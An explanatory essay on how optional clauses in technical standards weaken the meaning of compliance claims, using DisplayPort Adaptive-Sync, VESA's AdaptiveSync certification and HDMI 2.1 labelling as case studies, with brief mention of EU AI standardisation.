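# Optional clauses in voluntary technical standards and what a compliance claim means: from DisplayPort Adaptive-Sync to AI safety

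## What it means to say that a product meets a standard

A technical standard is a written description of how to make a product, carry out a process or run an organisation that many people agree to follow so that their results fit together. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known standards. Their joint drafting rules define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (ISO/IEC, 2021). Standards are normally voluntary. ISO and IEC note that their documents do not oblige anyone to follow them, although a law or contract that refers to one can.

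A firm that has gone to the trouble of following a standard usually wants its customers to know. It makes a compliance claim, which is a statement by a maker or a certifier that a product or organisation meets a named standard. (Standards bodies often prefer the words "conformance" and "conformity" for the same idea.)

Many standards have optional parts that a maker may leave out. Adaptive-Sync, for example, is an optional feature of DisplayPort, a standard for connecting screens to computers. Two makers can therefore truthfully print the same words on the box even if their products differ in a way that matters a good deal to a buyer. A buyer can't conclude from the word "compliant" alone that a product includes the optional parts of a standard.

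### Who writes standards, and why firms follow them

Committees write technical standards. In Europe the main bodies are CEN and CENELEC, where national delegations prepare the drafts and the national standards bodies vote on the final text (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). Other standards come from consortia, such as the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for web technology.

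Helping to write a standard takes time and money, so the firms that will use it tend to be well represented among its authors. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, lists industry dominance among its caveats about conventional technical standards. Outsiders can also find it hard to follow the drafting. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the drafting of European AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

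The most obvious reason for a firm to follow a voluntary standard is that its products have to work with other firms' products. A telephone that follows one firm's private rules is no use on another firm's network. Customers also ask for standards by name. Dubost, Rosenthal and colleagues (2005), in *QA Framework*, W3C's guide for specification writers, treat it as inevitable that vendors will claim conformance and purchasers will demand it, and note that regulations sometimes require the claim too.

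### Shall, should and may

Drafters use a small set of verbs to show how binding each clause is. In an ISO or IEC document, "shall" marks a requirement, and a maker whose product does not meet it cannot claim compliance. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, so drafters may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong".

"Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997), which defines the term for Internet standards, allows implementers to ignore a "should" for valid reasons, provided they first understand and weigh the full implications. But a maker can claim compliance whether it skipped a recommendation after a month of analysis or never read the clause, and a customer has no way to tell which.

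"May" marks an option, which a maker can leave out and still claim compliance. In Bradner's account, one vendor includes the item because a particular market requires it or because it improves the product, and another vendor omits it. A product without the option must still be able to work with a product that has it, "though perhaps with reduced functionality", and vice versa. This requirement limits the damage an omission can do when two machines exchange messages.

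Standards bodies use different vocabulary, which can confuse readers. Bradner uses "MUST" for a requirement. ISO and IEC forbid this and reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or, in one of their examples, the need for buildings in Japan to be earthquake-resistant. They also advise against "may not", because a reader could take it as either a ban or permission not to do something.

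*Recommendation X.290* (1995), an ITU-T telecommunications standard for conformance testing, separates mandatory requirements, which apply in all cases, from conditional requirements, which apply only when a stated condition holds. Options often come with conditional requirements. *Annex A (to Recommendation X.290, Part 1) Options* warns that the maker's choice "is not truly free" and gives the usual rule for a yes-or-no option: "if do, then do as specified." A maker that leaves the feature out therefore complies, but one that builds it and gets part of it wrong does not, even if its customers would prefer the imperfect version.

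### Why drafters write options at all

Standards make some features optional partly because of cost. A feature may need a better chip or more testing, and ISO and IEC acknowledge a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market "is prepared to pay for". If every feature were mandatory, manufacturers of cheap products would either stop making them or stop following the standard.

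Options also let a standard suit different uses. ISO and IEC let drafters offer several options where countries differ in legislation, climate or trade patterns. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal (2005), in *Variability in Specifications*, a companion to the W3C guide, list hardware limits, language and dependence on other technologies as further reasons for variation. They also argue that some variation can help products work together. Few firms will try to implement all of a very large specification, so a well-chosen part that many firms implement completely is more useful.

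When nobody knows yet whether a feature will work or whether anyone will build it, an optional clause lets a few makers try it without holding up the rest. Dubost and colleagues are wary of this. They tell drafters to ask implementers whether they ever expect to need the feature, and to consider removing features that remain unbuilt as the specification matures.

Committees also make clauses optional to reach agreement. Members of a committee that works by consensus have different products and different costs, and a member that would block a requirement will often accept an option. Dubost and colleagues advise groups not to make something optional just because they cannot decide, presumably because some groups do. An outsider can't tell from the word "may" in the finished text whether an option serves a real difference in use or is there because the committee could not agree.

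### Eight products, one claim

Suppose a standard contains ten requirements and three options, A, B and C, and a maker can include or omit each option independently. A product that meets the ten requirements complies whether it includes none, some or all of the options. This allows 2^3 = 8 different products, and the makers of all eight can truthfully make the same unqualified claim, one that names the standard but not the options.

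If the claim is true, a buyer can count on the product meeting the ten requirements, but it may not have option A. If 30% of compliant products have A, a buyer who knows only that a product complies should put the chance that it has A at 30%.

The buyer may still have learned something about A from the claim. If half of all products on the market comply and none of the others has A, the buyer should have put the chance of A at 15% before hearing the claim, and the claim doubles it to 30%. But that is still a poor basis for a purchase if A is the main reason for it.

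The absence of any mention of an optional feature is also evidence. Suppose that makers advertise A on 80% of the products that have it, and that nobody advertises it falsely. Of every 100 compliant products, 24 are advertised as having A, 6 have it without mention, and 70 lack it. If a box carries the compliance claim but doesn't mention A, the product is one of the remaining 76, and the chance that it has A is 6 in 76, or about 8%. The 30% figure applies to someone who sees only a list of compliant products, such as a purchasing officer working from a register. A shopper who reads the box should usually assume a lower chance.

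Real standards can allow far more than eight behaviours. Dubost and colleagues give the example of XSLT 1.0, a W3C language for transforming documents. Its drafters gave implementers six separate yes-or-no choices about whether to raise an error in particular situations, which allowed 64 different conformant behaviours. According to the guide, most implementers would have been content with a single choice about errors.

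Optional clauses can also cause problems for buyers who don't want a particular feature. ITU-T cautions that two products can conform to the same specification and still not work together fully. It recommends comparing the options each product supports before trying to connect them.

### Conformance clauses, profiles and lists of options

Drafters can make a compliance claim more informative, starting with the conformance clause, the part of a standard that sets out everything a maker must satisfy before claiming compliance. A good clause also specifies the wording of the claim. In the template from Dubost and colleagues, a claim includes the title, version and date of the specification, the kind of conformance claimed, the product's name and version, the date of the claim, and a link to a completed list of what the maker has implemented.

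A profile is a named combination of options that serves a particular function. SVG, a format for web graphics, has a profile for mobile phones named SVG Tiny, so a phone maker can claim SVG Tiny and a customer can look up what that includes. ISO and IEC want few profiles, each with a unique label so that people can tell products with different profiles apart. In the invented standard, a profile that required A and B would leave only C optional. A claim to meet that profile could describe two possible products, instead of the eight that fit the unqualified claim.

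The most complete remedy is a form on which the supplier declares whether a product supports each option. Telecommunications engineers call this an implementation conformance statement. The *Implementation Conformance Statement (ICS) proforma style guide* (1998), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, gives an example table with one row for incoming calls, which a product must support, and one for outgoing calls, which are optional. The supplier writes "Yes" or "No" beside each. A device that can receive calls but not make them would comply, and anyone who read the completed form before buying would know that it can't make calls.

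If its answers are true, such a form narrows the eight possible products in the invented example to one and removes the buyer's doubt about option A. But the form is only an inventory, and Dubost and colleagues stress that a "yes" on it does not mean that anyone has tested the feature. If one "yes" in twenty were wrong, a buyer who saw "yes" beside option A should put the chance that the product has it at 95%, which is still far better than 30%.

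Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal suggest a test for which options need this much documentation. If a customer would probably want to know at the time of purchase whether a product has the feature, drafters should consider making it a module, a substantial unit with its own name. Where a standard lists characteristics that suppliers can choose freely, ISO and IEC require suppliers to state their choice, for instance on a nameplate or label. For complex items, the two bodies prefer a list of performance data to an exhaustive set of performance requirements, except for health and safety requirements, where they rule this out. They give no reason, but a likely one is that a data sheet helps only the purchaser who reads it, not other people the product might injure.

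### Who stands behind the claim

A list of options is only as reliable as whoever filled it in. The maker may vouch for the product (first-party assessment) in a supplier's declaration of conformity, the subject of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004). A customer may check the product it is buying (second-party assessment). Or an independent body may examine the product (third-party assessment) and issue a written finding that it meets the standard, which is called certification. ISO does not certify anything itself, so a certificate against an ISO standard always comes from another organisation.

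A standard's name alone does not show which of these checks took place. ISO and IEC tell drafters to write requirements that a maker, a customer or an independent body could each assess, and to keep extra rules about assessment in a separate document or part. Others decide how independent the check must be. In the United States, according to StandardsPortal.org's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, the check should be more independent when the perceived risk from a non-compliant product is greater. An overly demanding procedure raises costs and delays products, but buyers won't have enough confidence in a product if the procedure is too light.

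Independent certification makes a false claim less likely, but if the certificate names only the standard, the chance that the product has option A is still 30%. The maker can list the product's options itself, but then the buyer has to trust that the list is accurate. Someone who needs option A for a serious purpose wants a certificate that covers that option by name.

Even that may not be enough if the requirements are weak. NTIA gives the example of standards that explain how to measure a risk but do not set the level at which it becomes unacceptable. This flexibility helps a standard stay useful over time, but in NTIA's view governments, the public and users of the technology then cannot take compliance as a sign that the risks are acceptably managed.

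In the European Union, a compliance claim can also carry legal weight. EU product laws typically state the results a product has to achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. When the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai emphasise that this effect comes from the citation and not from the standard itself. The maker still has to obey the law, but the burden of evidence shifts, since the maker can point to a method the authorities have already accepted instead of defending its own approach line by line. The Commission announced in October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard for high-risk AI systems, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma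 armonizada* (2026) reported. Regulators as well as buyers therefore need to know whether a product that lacks an option in a cited standard still achieves what the law requires.

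## DisplayPort Adaptive-Sync: an optional feature in a display standard

The Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), a consortium of computer and display companies, publishes the DisplayPort standard. In May 2014 it added Adaptive-Sync to DisplayPort 1.2a, which lets a screen redraw when a new picture is ready instead of at fixed intervals. Gamers had good reason to want this, but VESA let monitor makers omit it. Like option A in the invented standard, Adaptive-Sync was a feature that some buyers chose a monitor for but that a "DisplayPort 1.2a" label did not guarantee.

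### Tearing and stutter

A conventional monitor redraws its picture at a fixed refresh rate. At 60 hertz (Hz, or times per second), it redraws every 16.7 milliseconds. Games produce frames less regularly because the computer's graphics processor (GPU) has to calculate each one, and a scene full of explosions takes longer than an empty corridor.

*VESA DisplayPort Adaptive-Sync*, a white paper by two employees of the GPU maker AMD (Hussain and Parfitt, 2014), describes the choice this used to force on players. Suppose a frame takes 20 milliseconds to calculate. If the player has turned on the VSync setting, the GPU hands over new frames only in the short pause between redraws. This frame misses the redraw at 16.7 milliseconds, so the monitor shows the old frame again and the new one waits until 33.3 milliseconds. The player sees a stutter and feels a lag.

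With VSync off, the GPU swaps in the new frame as soon as it is ready. At 20 milliseconds the monitor is about a fifth of the way down the screen, so the top fifth shows the old frame and the rest shows the new one. If the view is moving, the two parts don't line up, which is called tearing.

A monitor with a variable refresh rate avoids both problems by waiting until the frame is complete, at 20 milliseconds, to start its redraw. This also helps with films, since 24 frames a second do not divide evenly into 60 redraws, so a fixed-rate screen has to show some frames for longer than others. A variable rate also saves power in laptops, because the screen can redraw less often when nothing is changing.

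### How the computer finds out what the display can do

A computer normally sends timing data along with the picture, as part of the "main stream attributes." A display with Adaptive-Sync must be able to ignore that timing data, and it shows that it can by setting a single bit, a yes-or-no value, in a register that the computer reads over the cable. A display must set this bit to indicate that it is capable of Adaptive-Sync, according to *drm/dp* (Navare, 2020), a change to the Linux operating system that lets graphics drivers read the bit. The display also reports its range of refresh rates in the identification data it sends to the computer.

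The graphics driver, the software that controls the GPU, reads both items. If the bit is set, the driver can turn the feature on and vary the gap between frames. The pixels still travel at full speed, so a 144 Hz monitor receives a frame in about 6.9 milliseconds. If a game produces 90 frames a second, or one every 11.1 milliseconds, the driver adds about 4.2 milliseconds to the pause before the next frame.

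If the bit is not set, the driver keeps to fixed timing and the picture appears as it always did. This is how Bradner's rule for options is supposed to work, but the owner gets no error message and sees only the tearing or stutter they may have bought the monitor to avoid.

The feature also does nothing unless the GPU supports it. NVIDIA, AMD's main rival in GPUs, began supporting Adaptive-Sync monitors only in 2019 (Smith, 2022, *VESA Launches Variable Refresh Display Performance Standards*). Intel's graphics hardware gained variable refresh rate in the same year. For almost five years, a customer could plug a monitor with Adaptive-Sync into an NVIDIA card and get no benefit from the feature.

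The capability bit and the reported range are in effect a small, machine-readable implementation conformance statement. The graphics driver can read them directly, so it never has to infer support from a version number. Shoppers couldn't read them before buying a display, so they had to rely on what the maker chose to print on the box.

### From laptop screens to DisplayPort 1.2a

Variable refresh rate existed before 2014. VESA had included it since 2009 in Embedded DisplayPort, the version of the standard for screens built into laptops and similar devices, where it was mainly used to save power. In 2013, NVIDIA began selling it to desktop gamers as G-SYNC, a proprietary system that required an NVIDIA module inside the monitor.

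AMD proposed that VESA extend the laptop feature to external monitors. When VESA (2014) announced the addition on 12 May, it quoted Syed Athar Hussain, AMD's display architect and vice-chairman of VESA's board, on the technical benefits. Hussain also wrote the white paper with another AMD employee. bit-tech's *DisplayPort gets G-Sync like Adaptive-Sync tech* described the new feature as equivalent to NVIDIA's and related to AMD's FreeSync. FreeSync is AMD's brand for variable refresh rate, and over DisplayPort it relies on Adaptive-Sync.

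The feature was cheap to adopt. VESA's members paid no licence fee for it, and many display components already supported it because it had been used in laptops.

VESA's announcement implied that Adaptive-Sync was optional without using the word. Near the end, it said that systems passing a separate Adaptive-Sync test would be allowed to carry a logo, so that consumers would know which DisplayPort-certified products had the feature. The logo would have been unnecessary if every certified product had it.

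Tom's Hardware's *FreeSync*, a review of AMD's system, was blunter and called the optional status the "biggest catch" in Adaptive-Sync. VESA's executive director supplied the specification documents for the review, and the Adaptive-Sync addendum was two pages long. No VESA member had to implement the feature, its certification was separate from DisplayPort's, and the promised logo did not yet exist. By then VESA had moved on to DisplayPort 1.3 and was preparing to add Adaptive-Sync to that version, also as an option.

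### The customer who read the version number

On 23 December 2014, a customer who had recently bought a Dell P2715Q monitor asked about FreeSync on Dell's support forum, in a thread titled *Freesync and P2715Q?* (2014). The customer had understood from AMD that FreeSync only required a monitor to support DisplayPort 1.2a. Dell claimed 1.2a support for several of its monitors, so it seemed that they would support FreeSync, which the customer called a "huge win" for games and films.

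Dell's community manager replied the same day that the user's manual didn't mention FreeSync or Adaptive-Sync and that, according to a review, the monitor did not support FreeSync.

The customer had mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. At the time, a monitor needed DisplayPort 1.2a to offer Adaptive-Sync, but a 1.2a monitor didn't have to offer it. The mistake was easy to make, partly because VESA had added the option to an existing version of the standard. Monitors designed before and after May 2014 could both truthfully carry the label "1.2a", so a buyer couldn't even use the number to tell whether the maker had known about the feature.

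Dell's representative had no list of supported options to consult, so the reply relied on someone else's review and on the fact that the manual didn't mention Adaptive-Sync. That omission was decent evidence that the monitor lacked the feature, since makers usually mention selling points. But the customer had already bought the monitor. If the specifications had included the line "Adaptive-Sync: no", the customer could have found out before the sale.

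### Having the feature and having it work well

A buyer who found "Adaptive-Sync" in a monitor's specifications knew that the monitor had the feature but not how well it worked, because the two-page addendum left a lot unspecified.

The maker had to state the monitor's variable refresh range, and the GPU had to stay within it, but the range depended on the panel and the chip that drives it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a monitor that can run at fixed rates of 24 Hz and 144 Hz but offers variable refresh only from 35 to 90 Hz. The GPU and its driver determined what happened when a game's frame rate left the range.

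Variable timing also interferes with overdrive, in which a monitor briefly applies more voltage than the final colour needs so that pixels change colour faster. The right amount depends on how long the frame will last, and with a variable refresh rate that isn't settled until the next frame arrives. The monitor has to estimate it from the previous frames. If the estimate is poor, moving objects leave a ghostly trail or a bright halo. Tom's Hardware reported that one Acer monitor would support overdrive together with FreeSync only after a firmware update, which the unit it tested did not have.

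VESA (2023), the specification for a later test programme, sets the same rule as ITU-T for makers that choose to include an option. The rule is sound, but it protects buyers only on the points the specification covers. A monitor with a narrow refresh-rate range and visible flicker could comply fully with a two-page text.

### NVIDIA tests 503 monitors

The best numbers on how often this happened come from NVIDIA. When it began to support Adaptive-Sync monitors in 2019, it set out to test every model available and award the label "G-SYNC Compatible" to those that passed. *G-SYNC Compatible Testing, Phase 1 Complete* (Burnes, 2019), published on NVIDIA's website that May, reports that 28 of 503 monitors passed (5.6%). Of the rest, 273 failed because their refresh range was too narrow and 202 because of flickering, blanking or other faults. Some monitors cut out mid-game, and some had to be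 switched off and on again and reconfigured every time.

A monitor passed the range test only if its highest variable refresh rate was at least 2.4 times its lowest. A monitor that covered 60 to 144 Hz would just pass, with a ratio of 2.4, while one that covered 48 to 75 Hz would fail, with a ratio of about 1.56.

The ratio matters because when a game's frame rate falls below the monitor's minimum, the driver can show each frame twice, a technique Smith calls low framerate compensation. A game running at 50 frames a second is too slow for the 60–144 Hz monitor, but with every frame doubled the monitor redraws at 100 Hz, which is within its range. On the 48–75 Hz monitor, a game running at 45 frames a second would need 90 redraws a second, which is too fast. Between 37.5 and 48 frames a second, neither single nor doubled frames fit that monitor's range, and the player sees tearing or stutter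 again.

In principle, a ratio of 2 would be enough for doubling to work at every frame rate just below the minimum. The extra 0.4 presumably gives the driver room to keep the monitor away from the edge of its range as a game's frame rate varies.

Narrow range was not the only problem. Excluding the 273 monitors with narrow ranges leaves 230, of which only 28, or about 12%, passed. A buyer who calculated the range from the specifications and chose a monitor with a wide one would still have had a poor chance of getting one that met NVIDIA's standard.

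NVIDIA had a commercial interest in these results because it was promoting its own G-SYNC technology. The article that announced the failures also recommended G-SYNC monitors, which it described as working from 1 Hz up to their maximum rate. NVIDIA also chose the pass mark. Anyone with a list of refresh ranges could check the 273 range failures, but the other 202 depended on NVIDIA's judgement of image quality. Smith observes that VESA later disclosed much more about its flicker and response-time requirements than either NVIDIA or AMD did.

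The 5.6% is also a share of models, not sales, and every monitor was measured against the needs of people who play demanding games. Burnes reports that 55% of the models had a maximum variable refresh rate below 75 Hz. Many of these were probably ordinary monitors whose makers had added a cheap feature. A 48–75 Hz monitor is poor for fast games, but its range is wide enough to play films smoothly. The figure therefore does not show that the other 94.4% of Adaptive-Sync models were defective.

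Even so, Smith gave a similar broad picture to NVIDIA's in an article for the hardware site AnandTech three years later, calling Adaptive-Sync displays "hit and miss", with widely varying ranges and inconsistent results. AMD's FreeSync programme could have distinguished good displays from bad ones, but Smith described its basic certification as weak. AMD introduced stricter tiers, called FreeSync Premium and FreeSync Premium Pro, in 2020.

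### VESA's separate logos

VESA (2022) acknowledged that many displays supported Adaptive-Sync but that no open standard existed for measuring how well they did so. In May 2022, eight years after adding the feature to DisplayPort, VESA kept it optional and launched two certification logos of its own: AdaptiveSync for gaming displays and MediaSync for displays that play video smoothly.

The test specification contains more than 50 tests. For the AdaptiveSync logo, a display's variable refresh range must cover at least 60 to 144 Hz, which is the same 2.4:1 ratio. VESA also limits flicker, how long pixels take to change shade, and how far they overshoot the intended shade. The display may not drop any frames, and for video, the time between frames may not vary by more than half a millisecond either way. For MediaSync, the range only has to cover 48 to 60 Hz, and VESA omits the limit on average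 pixel response time and the harshest flicker tests, in which the refresh rate changes abruptly, as it does in a game.

VESA requires testers to use the factory settings. Without this rule, a maker could pass the response-time test in one menu setting and the overshoot test in another, and ship the monitor in a third. The room must be between 22.5 and 24.5 °C, because liquid crystals move faster when they are warm. According to Smith, VESA had seen some displays' response times halve when the room was 5.5 °C warmer. Makers cannot certify their own products. They must send them to an authorised test centre and pay for the testing, although VESA charges nothing for certification. The display must also pass the ordinary DisplayPort tests.

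The AdaptiveSync logo includes the highest refresh rate the display reached in the tests, such as 144 or 240, so a shopper can read one of the most important facts about the feature from the box.

The labels a monitor buyer might meet differ a good deal in what they establish:

| Label | Who checks it | Variable refresh range | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisplayPort 1.2a | DisplayPort's own certification does not cover the feature | Possibly none | Not covered |
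| Adaptive-Sync, listed by the maker | Possibly nobody but the maker | Whatever the display offers | Not covered |
| G-SYNC Compatible | NVIDIA | At least 2.4:1 | NVIDIA's own checks for flicker, blanking and other faults |
| VESA MediaSync | Authorised test centre | At least 48–60 Hz | Limits on flicker, jitter, overshoot and dropped frames |
| VESA AdaptiveSync | Authorised test centre | At least 60–144 Hz | The same areas, plus pixel response time and flicker under rapid changes |

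A single ranking from worst to best would be misleading. VESA points out that a display with a range of 48 to 120 Hz could be good for games but would qualify only for MediaSync, because it doesn't reach 144 Hz. The same display would pass NVIDIA's range test, because its maximum refresh rate is 2.5 times its minimum.

### What the logos leave out

The certification's name is a weakness because it differs from the protocol's only by a hyphen. "Adaptive-Sync" is the protocol, which may work well or badly, and "AdaptiveSync" is the certification. VESA had to explain the difference in a note to editors at the end of its press release. TFTCentral's *VESA AdaptiveSync Certification Scheme and Logos* (2022), an analysis by a monitor review site, warned that consumers would confuse the two. The concern is reasonable, since a maker can truthfully print "supports Adaptive-Sync" on a monitor that would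 fail most of the certification tests.

TFTCentral also criticised the tests, saying their limits on pixel response time and overshoot were too generous. The limit on average response time is 5 milliseconds, which suits a 200 Hz display, but a 360 Hz display shows a new frame every 2.78 milliseconds. TFTCentral's most serious complaint was that VESA measured response time and overshoot only at the maximum refresh rate, although the feature exists to vary that rate. VESA at first defended this in its FAQ, saying that the panel always runs at full speed and only the pause between frames changes. After TFTCentral objected that overshoot does vary in practice, VESA corrected the answer and said it was looking into tests at several frame rates. The flicker tests already covered changing rates.

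VESA has revised the programme twice. VESA (2023) announced version 1.1, which raised the number of measured transitions between shades of grey from 20 to 64 and replaced the percentage limits on overshoot with limits based on what the eye can see. More than 75 display models had a certificate by then. VESA (2024) followed with version 1.1a, which left the test criteria unchanged but added an option. Some new monitors could run faster at a lower resolution, for example at 144 Hz in 4K and 280 Hz in 1080p, and their makers could now have both modes tested. VESA gave these displays a different logo that shows both resolutions and refresh rates, so a buyer can see whether the maker took up the option. In 2014, VESA could likewise have created a separate logo for displays that supported Adaptive-Sync.

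No major revision seems to have followed. In workshop slides from October 2025, VESA (2025) still listed the programme as revision 1.1.

Strict tests also mean that fewer products carry the logo. Smith expected most Adaptive-Sync displays on the market in 2022 to fall short, including most gaming displays, and VESA counted just over 100 certified products in January 2024. Its DisplayHDR programme, which certifies how well screens show very bright and very dark images, had certified more than 3,000 models by October 2025. DisplayHDR is five years older, but it also lets makers certify themselves and has an entry tier so easy to meet that Smith thought it made the brand "kind of meaningless" on its own. A buyer can learn more from the rarer logo, but its absence could mean either that the display failed or that its maker never paid for the test.

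Even on a certified display, Adaptive-Sync depends on the rest of the computer. In its instructions to testers, VESA warns about the "Activate Windows" watermark that appears on unlicensed copies of Windows. When the watermark was on the screen, hardware and software that had worked correctly could no longer use Adaptive-Sync properly, and the picture jittered.

### Adaptive-Sync in DisplayPort 2.1

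VESA sometimes turns an option into a requirement, though it has not done so with Adaptive-Sync. Image compression, for example, began as an optional part of DisplayPort. According to slides from VESA (2025), it became mandatory in the 2.x generation for devices that support the new, faster link speeds.

TFTCentral's *When is DisplayPort 2.1 Going to be Used on Monitors?* (2024) quotes VESA's list of requirements for version 2.1. A device must support compression and at least one of three other features: the faster link speeds, data packets for AdaptiveSync, or a type of repeater that keeps the signal clean on its way to the screen. This rule allows 2^3 − 1 = 7 combinations of the three features, and three of those combinations omit the AdaptiveSync packets.

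This is a looser kind of option than the one in 1.2a, because a maker that omits one feature has to supply another. It doesn't help a buyer who wants a particular one. TFTCentral was mainly worried about the link speeds, which most people assume are the whole point of version 2.1 and which a monitor sold as "DisplayPort 2.1" may lack. It asked makers to print the speeds and other capabilities next to the version number. (HDMI, the other common display connection, also treats variable refresh rate as an option.)

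VESA's descriptions of what version 2.1 requires are not easy to reconcile. When VESA announced the version, it mentioned mandatory support for both compression and Panel Replay, a power-saving feature, but the list that TFTCentral quotes doesn't include Panel Replay. A buyer who looked up the requirements could still be unsure what they are.

### Did it help that the feature was optional?

Adaptive-Sync spread widely. By 2019 NVIDIA had tested 503 monitor models that supported it and knew of 33 more that were no longer in production. Many of these monitors were inexpensive, and their makers could add the feature without redesigning a whole product line or paying a fee. By 2022 every major GPU maker supported Adaptive-Sync.

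It is harder to say how much the feature's optional status contributed to its spread. The absence of a licence fee must have helped, as did the components left over from laptops and AMD's need for an answer to G-SYNC, but all of these would have existed even if VESA had made the feature mandatory. However, a mandatory clause in version 1.2a would have disqualified monitors that already complied with that version, and makers of basic office monitors might have gone on claiming version 1.2. There is little evidence on this question, but the history does show that a feature can spread without being mandatory.

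A mandate would have let the Dell customer rely on the version number. It would have done little about the faults NVIDIA found, because all 503 monitors it tested already had Adaptive-Sync. If VESA had made the same two pages of text mandatory, monitors with the same narrow ranges and flicker could still have complied, and more of them would have been on sale.

Buyers therefore lacked both a line in the specifications showing whether a monitor had the feature and a test of whether it worked well. Makers could have added the line at almost no cost, but defining "well" and developing a test for it took VESA and more than two dozen of its member companies over two years. In the meantime, buyers relied on reviewers and on labels from AMD and NVIDIA, both of which sold graphics cards. In 2019, a buyer who knew only that a monitor supported Adaptive-Sync had about a one in eighteen chance of picking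 a model that met NVIDIA's standard.

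## HDMI 2.1: a version number that does not identify the features

HDMI is the usual connection on televisions and games consoles. Under its rules, a maker that advertises a version number must list the product's supported features beside it, a requirement that would have helped the Dell customer. Xiaomi could still sell an "HDMI 2.1" monitor in 2021 with only the capabilities that buyers associated with HDMI 2.0, and the organisation that licenses HDMI confirmed that Xiaomi was entitled to use the name.

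The HDMI Forum, a trade association mostly of electronics manufacturers, writes the specification. Its agent, HDMI Licensing Administrator, controls the trademarks. According to the agent's *Enforcement Search Tool*, only a licensed maker may use the HDMI name, and every finished product must pass compliance tests, at an authorised centre or through self-testing.

### The Xiaomi monitor

The Forum released HDMI 2.1 in November 2017. Audioholics' *HDMI 2.1 Compliance Certification Explained* (2022), a critique from a home-cinema site, lists six main features that people associate with it:

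- 4K video at 120 Hz, or 8K at 60 Hz
- variable refresh rate
- Auto Low Latency Mode, which puts a television into its fast "game mode" when a game starts
- eARC, which sends full-quality sound from a television back to an amplifier
- Quick Frame Transport, which shortens the delay before a frame reaches the screen
- Quick Media Switching, which removes the blank screen when the frame rate changes

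The first of these, 4K at 120 frames a second, depends on a faster link. A 4K picture has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, so at that rate, with 30 bits of colour per pixel, the video takes about 30 gigabits per second (Gbps). HDMI 2.0 has a bandwidth of 18 Gbps, of which encoding leaves 14.4 for data. HDMI 2.1 raised the bandwidth to 48 Gbps by adding a signalling method called Fixed Rate Link (FRL). It kept the older method, TMDS, so that old devices would still work.

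Xiaomi's 24.5-inch monitor had a resolution of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and a refresh rate of up to 240 Hz. Its product page advertised HDMI 2.1, and according to the small print, which Club386's *Buyers beware* gives in machine translation, the port "supports the TMDS protocol". An engineer would understand from this that the port lacked the fast link, but most shoppers would probably take TMDS support for an extra feature.

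TFTCentral asked the HDMI licensing body about the 2.1 label. Gruber (2021), a technology blogger who called the situation "a mess", reproduces the reply. The licensing body said that HDMI 2.0 "no longer exists", that its features are now a subset of 2.1, and that all the new capabilities of 2.1 are optional. It added that a device that claims 2.1 must also state which features it supports, so that there is "no confusion".

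### The rules as the licensing body explains them

HDMI Licensing Administrator published fuller answers in February 2022 in *What Does It Mean When Gear is Marketed as HDMI 2.1 Product?* Each 2.1 feature is optional, but a 2.1 product must support at least one. The product must pass tests for the 2.1 features it supports, and a maker that promotes compliance with 2.1 must list those features next to the claim.

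The "at least one" rule is weaker than it sounds. One of the questions is whether a product can claim 2.1 if it supports only features from HDMI 2.0, such as TMDS and 18 Gbps. The answer is yes, as long as it complies with the 2.1 specification. A product with nothing newer than HDMI 1.4b does not qualify. (Audioholics had reported three weeks earlier that 3D video, a feature from version 1.4, would be enough.)

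The rule allows all 64 possible combinations of the six features on Audioholics' list, since a product with none of them can still qualify on its HDMI 2.0 features. By contrast, the DisplayPort 2.1 rule required a device to have at least one of three listed items.

Makers also have little choice about the number. The licensing body now certifies new products only as 1.4b or 2.1, so a new monitor with 2.0-level features can't be certified as 2.0. A maker may keep describing an older product as 2.0 if it lists the features. Brad Bramy, the licensing body's vice-president of marketing, confirmed that a maker can also have the older product retested and then sell it as 2.1. Audioholics gives the example of a refurbished LG television from 2018, which could get a higher version number without any new features.

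### How a buyer can be misled when nobody breaks a rule

If a monitor like Xiaomi's passes its tests and the maker prints an accurate list of features beside "HDMI 2.1", the maker has done everything the rules require. But other people who describe the monitor tend to shorten that description. The headline of Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi releases a new 24.5-inch gaming monitor* ended with "HDMI 2.1 support" and no qualification. The headline was true, but a console owner who read nothing else could have bought the wrong screen.

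A television with older HDMI ports could also support a 2.1 feature that one with an HDMI 2.1 port lacked. Audioholics compares two Sony televisions from 2020. The X900H had an HDMI 2.1 port but supported no 2.1 features at launch, because Sony planned to add them through software updates. The A8H had HDMI 2.0a ports but supported eARC, a 2.1 feature, from the start.

### Should the number mean more?

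The licensing body makes features optional so that makers can choose what a product supports according to its market and price. Xiaomi's monitor, for example, needs about 12 Gbps for a 1,920 × 1,080 picture at 240 Hz and 24 bits per pixel. The old link can carry that, so a 48 Gbps port would have added capacity that the screen could not use.

A strict minimum could also have excluded good products. LG's 2021 OLED televisions handled 40 Gbps instead of 48, and some buyers accused LG of misrepresenting them. But TFTCentral's *How to Buy an HDMI 2.1 Display* puts the maximum output of the Xbox Series X at 40 Gbps and that of the PlayStation 5 at 32 Gbps, so neither console could use the missing 8 Gbps.

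These are good arguments for letting makers leave features out, but not for putting the new version number on products that lack the new features. Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, could not see why the licensing body had stopped certifying such products as HDMI 2.0, and speculated that makers and retailers didn't want to be left with "old" stock. A more innocent explanation is that one current specification with one set of tests is easier to maintain.

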